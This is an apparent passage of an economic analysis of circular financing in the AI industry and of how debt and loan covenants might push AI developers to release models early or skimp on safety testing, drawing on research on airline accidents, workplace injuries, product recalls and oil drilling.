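The Fed also said in its November report that the largest technology companies "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn", which would protect the rest of the financial system, according to The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026). A loss at Nvidia or Microsoft falls first on their shareholders, who can bear it better than a bank's depositors could. But this protection works only if the losses are small enough to absorb.

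### The telecom precedent

Equipment makers financed their customers in much the same way during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Lucent and Nortel, two of the largest, lent telephone and internet companies the money to buy their equipment, according to the BIS bulletin. Cisco did the same for internet companies buying routers and switches.

Foroohar describes how lending to customers went wrong for Cisco. The customers expected rapid growth and ordered more equipment than they needed. When the boom ended, many couldn't repay Cisco, so it cut back on lending, and customers that depended on those loans ordered less. By 2001 Cisco's orders had fallen sharply. Its exposure to financed leases was only $1.3 billion in March of that year, but much of its trouble came from losing customers who couldn't buy without its help. The amount a supplier has lent can therefore be a poor guide to the damage.

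Foroohar compares Cisco's $1.3 billion with MacroStrategy's figure of almost $700 billion for Nvidia, which would make Nvidia's vendor financing more than 500 times as large. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it doesn't adjust for inflation or Nvidia's much greater size, and because Cisco's figure covers one kind of lending while MacroStrategy's must cover many kinds of support.

Cisco mostly lent its customers money, which they had to repay on fixed dates, whereas Nvidia has bought shares in AI developers on a large scale. The developers don't have to repay that money, so each deal is safer for them, but Nvidia has no lender's claim if one of them fails.

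The biggest buyers are also financially stronger. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the Fed noted that hyperscalers' strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow, at least until 2026. This advantage is shrinking because Amazon and Alphabet now spend more than their operations bring in. AI developers also have paying users. OpenAI reported $2 billion of revenue a month at the end of March 2026, whereas much of the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid in the 1990s carried no traffic for years.

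In other respects the AI boom looks worse. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents a projection that AI construction will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US economic output a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the telecom boom took. The unused cable also kept most of its usefulness until demand caught up, but Barr pointed out that AI chips may not. Power lines and substations might last long enough, but they would be useful only in places that turn out to need the electricity.

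### The case for circular deals

Defenders of these deals argue that a chipmaker can judge a customer's prospects better than a bank can, because it sees how quickly the customer installs its chips and whether it comes back for more. A promising start-up that banks would turn away may therefore get money from its supplier on reasonable terms. The customer also gains more secure access to chips while they are scarce. The BIS economists accept both arguments but worry about the effect on the financial system as a whole.

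Hindustan Times argues for similar reasons that the deals are not necessarily a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money and earns nothing itself. The difference depends on sales to customers outside the loop. Barr said that the smaller companies "will eventually have to replace that funding" with revenue from paying customers. Some have made substantial progress. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia together promised to invest in it in November 2025, though that revenue is not yet enough to pay for the computing Anthropic has ordered.

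The defenders have some historical support. Foroohar writes that vendor financing tends to make booms and busts larger but rarely causes a full financial crisis. Railroad owners in 19th-century America lent farmers money to buy land, expecting to carry their crops. Some farmers borrowed too much and abandoned their land when harvests failed. Yet research she cites found that farmland would have been worth over 60% less in 1890 without the railroads. The benefits took decades to arrive, which would be too late for a lender whose chips will be obsolete in five years.

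Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November 2025 that the AI boom lacked the dot-com bubble's typical signs of risk, according to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025). He spoke before AI borrowing surged in 2026, so his judgment may no longer hold.

Wang and Chen's conclusion is more useful because they look at each part of the industry separately. They find that large listed companies such as Nvidia have high profits to support their share prices. The valuations of private AI developers are more doubtful, since circular financing and optimistic forecasts of profit margins may have raised them. If they are right, a supplier's investment in a developer is the weakest asset in the loop, and the supplier's core business is the strongest.

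The defenders' best argument is that a circular deal adds very little debt to the system when a profitable company pays for it with its own cash. This describes Nvidia's share purchases fairly well, but it describes SoftBank's investment in OpenAI less well. Lee reports that SoftBank sent OpenAI a final $10 billion on October 1, 2026, using money from bonds it had sold in September. OpenAI received the money as equity and owes no interest on it, but SoftBank owes its bondholders $10 billion whatever happens to OpenAI.

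### Why Barr worries more about forced selling

Barr considers the share stakes a relatively small part of the balance sheets of the companies that hold them. He worries more about forced selling by investors who bought shares with borrowed money, which he calls rapid deleveraging.

Losses can spread among hedge funds that have never lent to an AI company. For example, a fund with $100 million of its own might borrow another $200 million and buy $300 million of AI shares, with a bank that lets it hold shares worth up to three times its own money. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $270 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $70 million. It may now hold only $210 million of shares, so it has to sell $60 million, or 22% of its shares. If other funds are selling at the same time, the price falls again and they all have to sell more.

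Conditions in late 2026 made this more plausible than usual. 樊 reports that the Fed found hedge funds' borrowing at its highest since its data began in 2013, with much of it at a small number of funds. Foroohar attributes about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, to businesses that depend directly or indirectly on AI. The largest banks have plenty of capital to absorb losses on their loans to hedge funds, which is one reason Barr doesn't predict a banking crisis. But he expects that a large fall in AI shares would slow the economy, because companies would build less and households would feel poorer and spend less.

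Circular deals make such a fall more likely and harder to stop. They can lead investors to overestimate demand, as in the example of the $175 billion, so one disappointing quarter could lower the value of many companies at once. A lower share price then makes it more expensive for a developer to raise money by selling shares, which is how Anthropic and OpenAI have covered much of their spending so far.

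## The argument that fixed payments leave less room for caution

An AI developer that owes billions of dollars a month whatever it earns may release a model sooner than it would otherwise think wise. That argument rests on five premises:

1. Developers or their suppliers owe fixed sums.
2. Costly caution reduces or delays the cash that pays those sums.
3. The developer can't cheaply borrow or raise money to cover the gap.
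4. The people who decide on safety feel the pressure.
5. They respond by cutting caution instead of something else.

The argument applies to a company only if it meets all five conditions. It doesn't apply to Alphabet, for example, which has enough savings to pay for a long delay without outside funding.

The last premise rests on theory that economists developed for ordinary companies between the 1970s and the 1990s, and applying it to AI developers is an inference. A recent AI policy framework is closer to the subject. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) warns that building AI infrastructure exposes investors to losses if returns arrive late, and that governance may respond too slowly to change course. But it describes whole economies and offers concepts rather than a test, so it doesn't show that late returns would change a developer's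 decision about a particular model.

### A developer that holds back a model

Suppose a developer has revenue of $5 billion a month. Variable costs, which rise and fall with sales, take 30% of it. It also owes $3 billion a month in interest, rent and minimum computing bills, and has $6 billion in cash. The developer finds that its newest model is good at breaking into computer systems, so it holds the model back while working on safeguards, and revenue falls by 20%. The last column shows the same delay at a developer that owes $2 billion a month.

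| Each month | Before the delay | During the delay | During the delay, with smaller fixed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.0bn | $4.0bn | $4.0bn |
| Variable costs | $1.5bn | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |
| Left for fixed payments | $3.5bn | $2.8bn | $2.8bn |
| Fixed payments | $3.0bn | $3.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Surplus or deficit | +$0.5bn | −$0.2bn | +$0.8bn |
| Coverage ratio | 1.17 | 0.93 | 1.40 |

The delay turns a surplus of $0.5 billion a month into a deficit of $0.2 billion. The developer's cash would cover that deficit for 30 months. But if a loan covenant requires a coverage ratio of at least 1.1, the developer breaks it at the first quarterly test.

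Even a one-month delay would fail the test, because the developer would have $9.8 billion that quarter to cover $9 billion of payments, a ratio of 1.09. The longest delay that would pass is about 26 days. If the lender tested the past twelve months together, the developer could hold back the model for almost three and a half months.

This developer therefore has 30 months before it runs out of money, but less than one month before its lender can intervene. The wording of a covenant can matter more than the size of the debt. A developer funded mainly by selling shares may have no such covenant and could use the full 30 months.

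With fixed payments of $2 billion, the coverage ratio stays at 1.40 and the developer could continue the delay indefinitely. The comparison is a little unfair, since the extra $1 billion a month buys computing that helps to earn the $5 billion. If the developer with the smaller payments earned only $4 billion to begin with, a 20% fall would leave it $2.24 billion to cover $2 billion of payments, a ratio of 1.12, which would still barely pass the test.

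### Who owes the money

Much of the debt behind AI data centers is owed by landlords and cloud companies, which don't decide when a model is safe to release. Beignet's bondholders can't tell Meta to release a model sooner, and Oracle's bondholders have no contract with OpenAI. If a developer pays its cloud bill on time, the supplier has no obvious way to influence the developer's safety decisions, however much the supplier has borrowed.

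Suppliers often protect themselves with take-or-pay contracts, which can put as much pressure on a developer as a loan. The pressure stays with the supplier only if the developer can end the contract at little cost, as Anthropic can with xAI.

Suppliers also gain influence when a developer needs more time to pay or more computing capacity. A cloud company with heavy debts may refuse to postpone a bill, or may offer its next data center to a customer that is growing faster. This pressure is indirect, and it is weaker when the developer can choose among several suppliers.

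Some companies both borrow and develop models. SpaceX has to make lease payments on Nvidia chips and also decides when to release Grok. Meta and Alphabet also do both, but their other businesses bring in far more cash than their leases require.

### How much cash caution uses up

Some caution costs a developer very little, because idle training chips can serve customers and some buyers will wait for a delayed model. Suppose the developer in the example rents out spare training chips for $300 million a month while it holds back its model. That turns the $200 million deficit into a $100 million surplus, but the coverage ratio is only 1.03. The developer would need $500 million a month in rent to satisfy its lender. It might manage that while computing is scarce, but probably not in a slump.

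Caution can also save money by preventing an accident. A six-month delay would cost the developer $4.2 billion in revenue, net of variable costs. If an accident would cost it $40 billion, the delay would pay for itself if it made the accident at least 10.5 percentage points less likely. A smaller reduction could still make the delay worthwhile for the public, who would suffer some of the harm.

A delay can break a loan covenant even when its expected savings exceed the lost revenue. The lender's test counts only the revenue the developer loses now, not the avoided accident, which might have happened years later or never. Cash pressure therefore affects decisions to hold back a finished product the most, and affects training pauses or ordinary testing much less.

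However, a training pause can reduce sales long after it ends, because a developer whose next model arrives six months late may lose customers to rivals. This matters most to a company that, like Anthropic, has ordered computing on the assumption that its sales will keep growing.

### Whether outside money can cover the gap

The largest developers have raised money easily. A company with savings as large as Anthropic's could cover the example's $200 million monthly deficit for decades.

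Investors gave developers that money because they expected rapid growth, and they might be less generous to a developer that had just announced a long delay. Because the developer would know more about the problem than they did, investors might also suspect that the model was much more dangerous than the developer admitted, or that it didn't work.

Myers and Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions*, showed how such doubts can stop a company from raising money for something worthwhile. Suppose a developer's managers know the company is worth $100 billion, but investors alarmed by a delay will value it at only $50 billion. To raise $5 billion, the developer must give new shareholders about 9.1% of the company. With the cash, the company is worth $105 billion, so the new shareholders' stake is worth about $9.5 billion. Raising the money therefore costs the existing shareholders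 about $4.5 billion, and they may prefer to release the model instead.

Myers and Majluf found that companies in this position tend to rely on their own cash, and to prefer borrowing to issuing shares when they need outside money. But a developer close to breaking a covenant may not be able to borrow more. A developer with large savings can avoid the whole problem.

Secured loans are also poorly suited to funding a safety delay. A lender can finance $1 billion of chips because it can seize them after a default, but a $1 billion loan to cover sales lost during a delay leaves it with no collateral. A developer that is short of cash may therefore be able to borrow for its next data center but not for the time it needs to make a model safe. This is an inference from how chip-backed loans work, and it wouldn't apply to a developer with good enough credit to borrow without collateral.

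### Whether the people who decide feel the pressure

The researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities don't usually negotiate with lenders. If those researchers made the final decision on releases, strict loan terms might make little difference. A developer could also keep its finance staff out of safety decisions.

But a long delay costs enough that executives would normally have to approve it, and the same executives are responsible for paying the company's debts. They may also have personal reasons to fear bankruptcy. *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) points out that managers have an incentive to avoid bankruptcy if they would lose well-paid jobs that they couldn't easily replace. It also notes that a company at high risk of bankruptcy has to pay executives more to accept the risk of losing their jobs.

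An executive can give in to financial pressure without overruling anyone. In the example, the chief executive knows that holding back the model for a month means asking the lender for a waiver. He might ask the testers for stronger evidence of danger than he would have wanted a year earlier, or give them three weeks for work that needs six. Outsiders could rarely tell such a decision from an honest disagreement about the evidence, so this premise, though plausible, is very hard to check.

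A developer can reduce the pressure by committing, before it borrows, to delay any model that fails certain tests, and by negotiating covenants that allow for the delay. *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) compares loan covenants to the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast, because companies accept limits on choices that may tempt them later. A written safety commitment could work the same way, but a company can usually rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, while it needs its lender's consent to change a loan.

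### What a developer would cut first

A company that is short of cash can stop hiring, spend less on advertising or postpone a new office before it cuts safety. Safety testing is often too small an expense for cutting it to help much. A developer that spent $50 million a month on tests could cancel them all and cover only a quarter of the deficit in the example, while making an expensive accident more likely.

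This is a good reason to doubt that testing budgets would be cut first. Holding back a finished model is different, because releasing it would bring in another $700 million a month after variable costs, three and a half times the deficit. To satisfy the covenant by saving money instead, the developer would have to cut its variable costs by $500 million a month, or more than 40%. It can't cut the fixed payments without its creditors' agreement.

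Releasing the model would therefore solve the cash problem faster than anything else the developer could do. Whether its owners would accept the danger depends on who would bear the losses. Economists have found several reasons why the owners of an indebted company might take a risk they would refuse if it had no debt.

### Gambling with lenders' money

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they have invested but don't have to pay the company's debts. Jensen and Meckling showed how this encourages risk-taking. If a company owes much more than its owners have invested, the owners keep most of the gains from a successful gamble and the lenders bear most of the losses from a failed one. Economists call this risk-shifting.

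Suppose a developer owes $30 billion. If it holds back a model to finish testing it, the company will be worth $32 billion. If it releases the model now, there is an even chance that the company will be worth $44 billion or that an accident will reduce its value to $14 billion.

| Choice | Value of the company | Owners' share | Lenders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back and test | $32bn | $2bn | $30bn |
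| Release now and it goes well | $44bn | $14bn | $30bn |
| Release now and have an accident | $14bn | $0 | $14bn |
| Release now, on average | $29bn | $7bn | $22bn |

Releasing the model makes the company worth $3 billion less on average, yet the owners' expected share rises by $5 billion. Jensen and Meckling's equation explains the difference:

owners' gain = lenders' loss − fall in the company's value

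Here the lenders expect to lose $8 billion, of which $5 billion goes to the owners and $3 billion is lost altogether. If the developer owed only $10 billion, the lenders would be repaid in full even after an accident. The owners would then expect $22 billion from testing and $19 billion from an early release, so they would test.

Lenders will charge a higher interest rate if they expect the company to gamble, so the owners pay for that risk when they borrow. Jensen and Meckling concluded that owners would therefore benefit from promising to be careful, and may accept covenants or pay for outside audits to make the promise believable. But they thought covenants could never remove the problem, because lenders would have to regulate almost every part of the business to do so. A lender to an AI developer would need to know which tests a model should pass and whether the developer had run them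 properly.

The theory fits owner-managers better than hired managers. A manager who doesn't own shares would get little of the $14 billion from a successful gamble and might lose his job after a failed one, so he has good reason to be careful. A founder with a large shareholding is closer to the owner in Jensen and Meckling's model. But the model doesn't account for the possibility that some founders may care enough about a company's mission or the public to turn down the $5 billion.

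### Precautions that mainly help lenders

Debt can also stop a company from paying for a precaution that would be worth the money. Myers considered a company with risky existing debt that has to make new investments to keep its value. Its shareholders may refuse to pay for an investment if the lenders will receive much of the benefit. Economists now call this problem debt overhang.

Suppose a developer is worth $40 billion and has a 10% chance of an accident that would halve its value. It could remove that risk with $1.5 billion of testing. The testing would prevent an expected loss of $2 billion, so it's worth doing. The table gives expected values.

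| | Owners' share if the company has no debt | Owners' share if it owes $30bn | Lenders' share of the $30bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $38.0bn | $9.0bn | $29.0bn |
| Test | $38.5bn | $8.5bn | $30.0bn |

Without debt, the owners gain $0.5 billion from the test, so they pay for it. With $30 billion of debt, they would lose $0.5 billion by paying for it, because half of the $2 billion benefit would go to the lenders, who contribute nothing to the cost.

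Myers found that the problem is worse for spending that makes a company less risky, because lenders receive more of the benefit. Safety testing is often that kind of spending. It may not increase sales, and its main financial benefit may be to make the company less likely to fail.

The two sides could solve the problem by negotiating. If the lenders forgave $0.75 billion of debt in exchange for the test, the owners would have $9.25 billion and the lenders $29.25 billion, and both would be better off than without the test. Myers thought such deals were possible but costly, because lenders can't rely on managers' estimates and have to make their own. An AI developer's lenders would have to judge how dangerous a model is and what the testing would achieve.

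Short-term loans can also help, because a debt due before the company decides on an investment doesn't distort the decision. But a developer that depends on short-term loans has to refinance more often, and a safety delay could make that harder. Myers also regarded limits on dividends as a partial remedy, since owners who can't take cash out of a company have more reason to spend it well. An AI developer, though, might spend the cash on more chips instead of testing.

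Risk-shifting and debt overhang both require a real chance that lenders won't be repaid in full. They have little relevance to Microsoft or Alphabet, whose lenders can be almost certain of repayment. They are more likely to affect a developer whose future depends on rapid growth, particularly late in a slump. Even a developer that hasn't issued bonds could be affected, because a cloud supplier with a long take-or-pay contract would also lose money if the developer failed.

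### Accidents that cost more than the company has

An AI accident could also hurt people who have no contract with the developer. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but they can't collect more than it has. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a defendant who can't pay a judgment in full.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm, and who has no more to fear from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, and might spend too little on making it safe, because other people would bear most of the losses.

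Suppose a developer worth $20 billion can spend $300 million on a test that reduces the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The test is worth $1 billion to society. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any accident it causes, the developer can lose at most $20 billion. The test is then worth only $200 million to the developer, so the developer doesn't run it.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If running the test counts as reasonable care, the developer avoids all liability by running it. Without the test, its expected loss is 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million, so spending $300 million on it makes sense.

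Borrowing can reverse that decision. If secured lenders have first claim on $10 billion of the developer's assets, the owners have only $10 billion to lose. Their expected loss from skipping the test is then $200 million, which is less than the test costs. Shavell's model considers a company's assets, not its debts, so extending it to borrowing is an inference, but one that follows directly from his reasoning.

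The choice between strict liability and negligence isn't settled. Shavell treated care as something like effort, which doesn't use up money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care does cost money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence does. AI safety involves both kinds of care, since a careful decision may take only attention while a large test uses expensive computing. A negligence rule also works well only if courts can decide what reasonable care means, which is hard for a technology that changes every few months.

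Governments could require companies to hold enough assets or insurance before they do something dangerous. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell argues that such rules can improve both companies' decisions about whether to take part in an activity and their efforts to make it safe. But a minimum asset rule may exclude useful companies that have little money. Compulsory insurance works best when the insurer can see how careful the company is. Otherwise, an insured company may become less careful because someone else will pay.

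### Reputation and competition

A developer that hopes to sell its models for many years has a reason to protect its reputation, even when customers can't judge a model's safety for themselves. Heavy debt can weaken that reason. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt sometimes makes it harder for a company to convince customers that it will keep quality high. If the company might not survive, its owners have less to gain from customers' future loyalty. Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty*, found that supermarkets with heavy debt ran short of goods more often, a real case of companies saving cash at customers' expense.

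Maksimovic and Titman also found that debt can have the opposite effect when a company's assets would fetch a high price in liquidation. A plausible reason is that, without debt, the owners could ruin the company's reputation, close it and keep the money from selling its equipment. If the company is in debt, its lenders get that money first.

An AI developer that rents its chips has little equipment to sell, and much of its value depends on customers' trust, so it looks more like the company whose promises of quality become less convincing as its debts grow. A neocloud that owns its chips is closer to the other case, as long as used chips are valuable. Reputation also gives little protection against harms that customers don't care about or can't trace to the developer.

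Debt can affect competition between developers too. *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, a 1986 article by Brander and Lewis, studied two rival companies that first decide how much to borrow and then how much to produce. Once a company has borrowed, its owners care mostly about the outcomes in which it survives. Demand tends to be strong in those outcomes, so the owners plan for strong demand and produce more. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* explains that this can force the rival to produce less, but if both companies borrow, both produce more and earn lower profits.

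In AI, the same incentive could lead developers to order more computing and sell access to their models more aggressively. Companies might try to renegotiate their debts once they saw the damage, but *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* finds that borrowers and lenders may fail to agree if one side knows more than the other. The economic model is about how much companies produce, not how safe their products are. It also assumes that a rival responds to greater output by cutting its own, while an AI developer might respond by releasing its next model sooner.

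### How debt and backers could encourage caution

Debt can make managers more careful with money. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers with more cash than good projects tend to waste it on growth. He pointed to large oil companies, which kept spending heavily on exploration in the early 1980s. An analysis of 30 of them found the spending earned less than 10% a year before tax. If such a company borrows and pays the money out to shareholders, it has to use its future cash to repay lenders and can't waste as much.

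An AI developer under that kind of pressure might cancel a reckless expansion. But Jensen's argument was about companies that pay the borrowed money out to shareholders, while AI companies generally keep it and build data centers. He also thought debt would do less good in fast-growing companies with no spare cash, because they regularly have to raise money from investors and explain their plans. That describes most AI developers. And if investors consider safety research a waste, pressure to cut waste could lead developers to be less cautious.

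Lenders have a more direct reason to fear accidents. In the risk-shifting example, they expected $30 billion if the developer finished its tests and $22 billion if it released the model early. They would get none of the extra profit from a success. A sensible lender might therefore waive a covenant to allow a short safety delay, or require independent testing before it lent.

How much a lender cares about accidents depends on what protects its loan. A lender relying on Meta's payments to CoreWeave may have little interest in whether another customer's model is safe. A lender with a claim on chips can hope to rent them to someone else if a developer fails. That lender would worry more about an accident that led governments to restrict AI everywhere, because the chips could lose value. No lender has a financial reason to prevent harm to the public that doesn't affect repayment.

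Strategic backers can also give a developer more time, particularly when they buy its shares, as Nvidia agreed to do with OpenAI. A large shareholder may also want to prevent an accident that would damage its investment. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic had grown to $60.6 billion by February 2026. An accident that halved the value of that stake would have cost Amazon about $30 billion on paper.

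Grogan is much more worried about such relationships. He argues in a sharply critical preprint that an ordinary investor wants a start-up to spend less on computing, while an investor that also sells the computing benefits when it spends more, so nobody is left to insist on restraint. He is writing about wasteful spending, so the idea that the same backers would discourage safety delays is an inference. A supplier that sells computing by the month may be content with a developer that spends six months testing on its chips, but it has more reason to object if the developer wants to use fewer of them.

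Grogan also overstates his case. A cloud company gives up other sales when it uses scarce chips for a start-up's work, so it still has a reason to ask whether the start-up will succeed. Nvidia's finance chief asked such questions about the company's guarantees, and Nvidia scaled some back.

Finally, expensive credit slows construction. A company that can afford $1 billion a year in interest can borrow $20 billion at 5%, but only $12.5 billion at 8%. If fewer data centers open, developers may have less computing power to train larger models, and researchers may have more time to make existing ones safe. Expensive credit helps mainly by holding back projects that companies haven't started. A developer that has already signed its contracts still owes the full amount, and high rates make it more expensive to borrow to cover those payments during a delay.

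## How debt affected safety in other industries

Economists have tested whether companies become less safe when money is short, but they have not yet studied AI developers. Most of the evidence comes from airlines and factories. It generally shows more accidents, injuries and product recalls at companies with weak finances. The differences tend to be modest, and some studies found no effect or the opposite effect.

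### Airline accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax, with its accidents in the following year. She used the earlier year's margin so that the cost of an accident couldn't reduce it. She also controlled for differences in flight length, experience and routes.

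An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a figure varies) in the margin, or 7.6 percentage points, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, but it became larger and more reliable when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. The result is therefore less likely to be explained by some airlines having good managers who both earned profits and avoided accidents.

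The link was strongest at the smaller airlines. The table shows what happened when an airline's margin was one percentage point higher. Incidents are dangerous events, such as near collisions, that cause no serious injury or damage. Rose had figures for them only from 1981 to 1986.

| Size of airline | Change in accidents | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% to 3% fewer | 4% to 8% fewer |
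| Medium | 0.4% to 1.8% fewer | 2% to 3% fewer |
| Large | Between 0.7% fewer and 0.2% more | 0.7% to 1.4% more |

Rose suggested that the largest airlines might raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, might supervise them more strictly. The incident figures are less reliable than the accident figures because airlines have some choice about which incidents to report. If struggling airlines hid more of their incidents, the true link at small airlines would be stronger than the measured one.

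Operating margin leaves out interest, so these results reflect profit more than debt. Rose also tested interest coverage, which measures how easily an airline's earnings can pay its interest. Better coverage was associated with fewer reported incidents at medium and large airlines but more at small ones, and taken together the results were too weak to rule out chance.

Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, found some evidence that debt itself affected the likelihood of accidents, but only at airlines with negative equity, meaning that they owed more than they owned. This account of their findings comes from a summary in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016). The theory of risk-shifting predicts greater risk-taking in that situation because the owners have little left to lose. The result gives no reason to think that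 ordinary borrowing made airlines dangerous, and it comes from a small number of companies in one industry.

Debt may do more harm before a bankruptcy than during one. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios (2013) measured lost bags and late flights at US airlines. Service got worse when an airline was in financial distress but improved in bankruptcy. A likely reason is that a US bankruptcy court stops most creditors from collecting while a company reorganizes, which can leave a bankrupt airline with more cash for its flights than one still struggling to pay its creditors. Lost bags and late flights aren't safety failures, though, and a bankrupt airline may also run better because it dropped its worst routes.

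Later research complicates Rose's finding. According to a Brigham Young University news release, a study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely.

Airlines therefore seem to have been at greatest risk when they were close to their goals. Managers may be most tempted to save on maintenance or training when a small saving would let them reach a target. If so, a loan covenant could have a similar effect on an AI developer. If the covenant required a coverage ratio of at least 1.2 and the developer's ratio was 1.19, releasing a model a week early might be enough to comply. If the ratio was 0.8, the developer would need the lender's help even if it released the model early.

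### Injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw carried out the most thorough of these studies. They matched US government records of injuries at 25,380 workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. Nearly 8,000 of the workplaces appeared more than once, so they could compare injuries at the same workplace as its owner's debt changed.

When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets, or one standard deviation, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year. A factory with 353 employees, the average in the study, would have about 15 injuries a year at the average rate, so a 5.6% increase is slightly less than one more injury a year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. The link between debt and injuries was stronger in industries that use a lot of buildings and machinery.

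In *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety that companies short of cash often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". Skipping training may not hurt anyone for years, but a company faces consequences within weeks if it misses an interest payment.

Past debt predicted injuries but future debt didn't, so injuries were unlikely to have caused the borrowing. Even so, Cohn and Wardlaw warned against treating this comparison as strong evidence that debt caused the injuries. A badly run company might have both high debt and more injuries, and a fast-growing one might borrow heavily while its new employees were still learning to work safely. A company's cash holdings also stopped predicting injuries once the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time.

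They therefore looked for events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due. Large swings in oil prices changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses. In each case, the researchers matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how their injuries changed.

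| Event | Change in cash | Estimated change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | More for companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer | The researchers had to estimate how much cash companies gained |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Less for companies with debt falling due | 11.9% more | Injuries at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends |
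| Oil prices, 2002–09 | More for oil companies when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 19 oil companies owned the affected workplaces |

These percentages describe a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets, or $1.46 billion for a company with $10 billion of assets. The actual events changed cash flow by less. The tax holiday gave the average affected company a little over a quarter as much cash relative to its assets, so injuries fell by only about 2.4%. When the researchers compared only workplaces in the same industry, the tax-holiday result held in one statistical model but not in another.

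All three tests point in the same direction despite having different flaws, so together they make a good case that a shortage of cash causes some injuries. In the tax and oil tests, the extra cash also reduced injuries more at companies with more debt. The credit-crisis test is the most relevant to AI because it concerns refinancing risk, but its two groups were less alike than those in the other tests.

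Lenders can make the problem worse when they intervene. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke a loan covenant and finds that lenders' intervention led to more injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees, which it attributes to pressure to cut costs. Earlier research had focused on the benefits of lenders' monitoring. An AI developer's lender could ask for more safety testing in return for waiving a breach, but this result suggests that it might ask for lower spending instead. However, companies that break covenants are usually in trouble already, so it is hard to separate the lenders' effect from that of the trouble.

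In 2003, however, Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that the study didn't compare each company with itself over time, and that a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. Those criticisms are fair, but debt could plausibly improve safety. It may force managers to run a factory more efficiently, and a well-organized factory may be safer.

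Workplace injuries across the economy also tend to rise in booms, when companies usually earn more. Busy factories hire inexperienced workers and push everyone harder. AI developers are growing much faster than an ordinary factory does in a boom, so they could become less careful even without debt.

### Product recalls and early oil wells

Debt also seems to affect product safety. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of default, were more likely to recall a product. Their recalls were also more frequent and more serious. Like Cohn and Wardlaw, they looked at companies with debt falling due when the financial crisis began, and found that those companies had more recalls.

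Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because the company often helps decide whether to issue one. A careful manufacturer might recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. If indebted companies were slower to admit faults, recall figures would tend to understate the effect of debt. The similar results for injuries and recalls in the financial crisis make coincidence less likely, but the companies with debt falling due may have differed from others in ways that affected both.

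Injury and recall studies mostly concern how much a company spends on safety. For an AI developer, the most expensive precaution is often a delay, and the best evidence on how debt affects timing comes from oil and gas. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) examined individual projects at 69 companies. Highly indebted companies finished projects early and accepted lower long-run returns, especially shortly before they renegotiated their debts. The paper concluded that they were trying to increase the value of their collateral.

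Suppose a well would be worth $10 million if a company waited a year to drill it, but only $9 million if it drilled now. The company's bank will lend $5.4 million against a finished well and $2 million against an undrilled site. Drilling now costs the company $1 million in value but lets it borrow another $3.4 million. A company with plenty of cash would wait, but one about to negotiate with its bank might drill now.

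An AI developer might release a model early for a similar reason, to show higher revenue before it refinances a loan. The oil study supports that part of the argument better than the injury studies do. But it measured lost profit, not accidents, and a finished model isn't collateral the way a producing well is. Investors might also lend less to a developer that released a dangerous model just before asking them for money.

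### Nuclear plants under new owners

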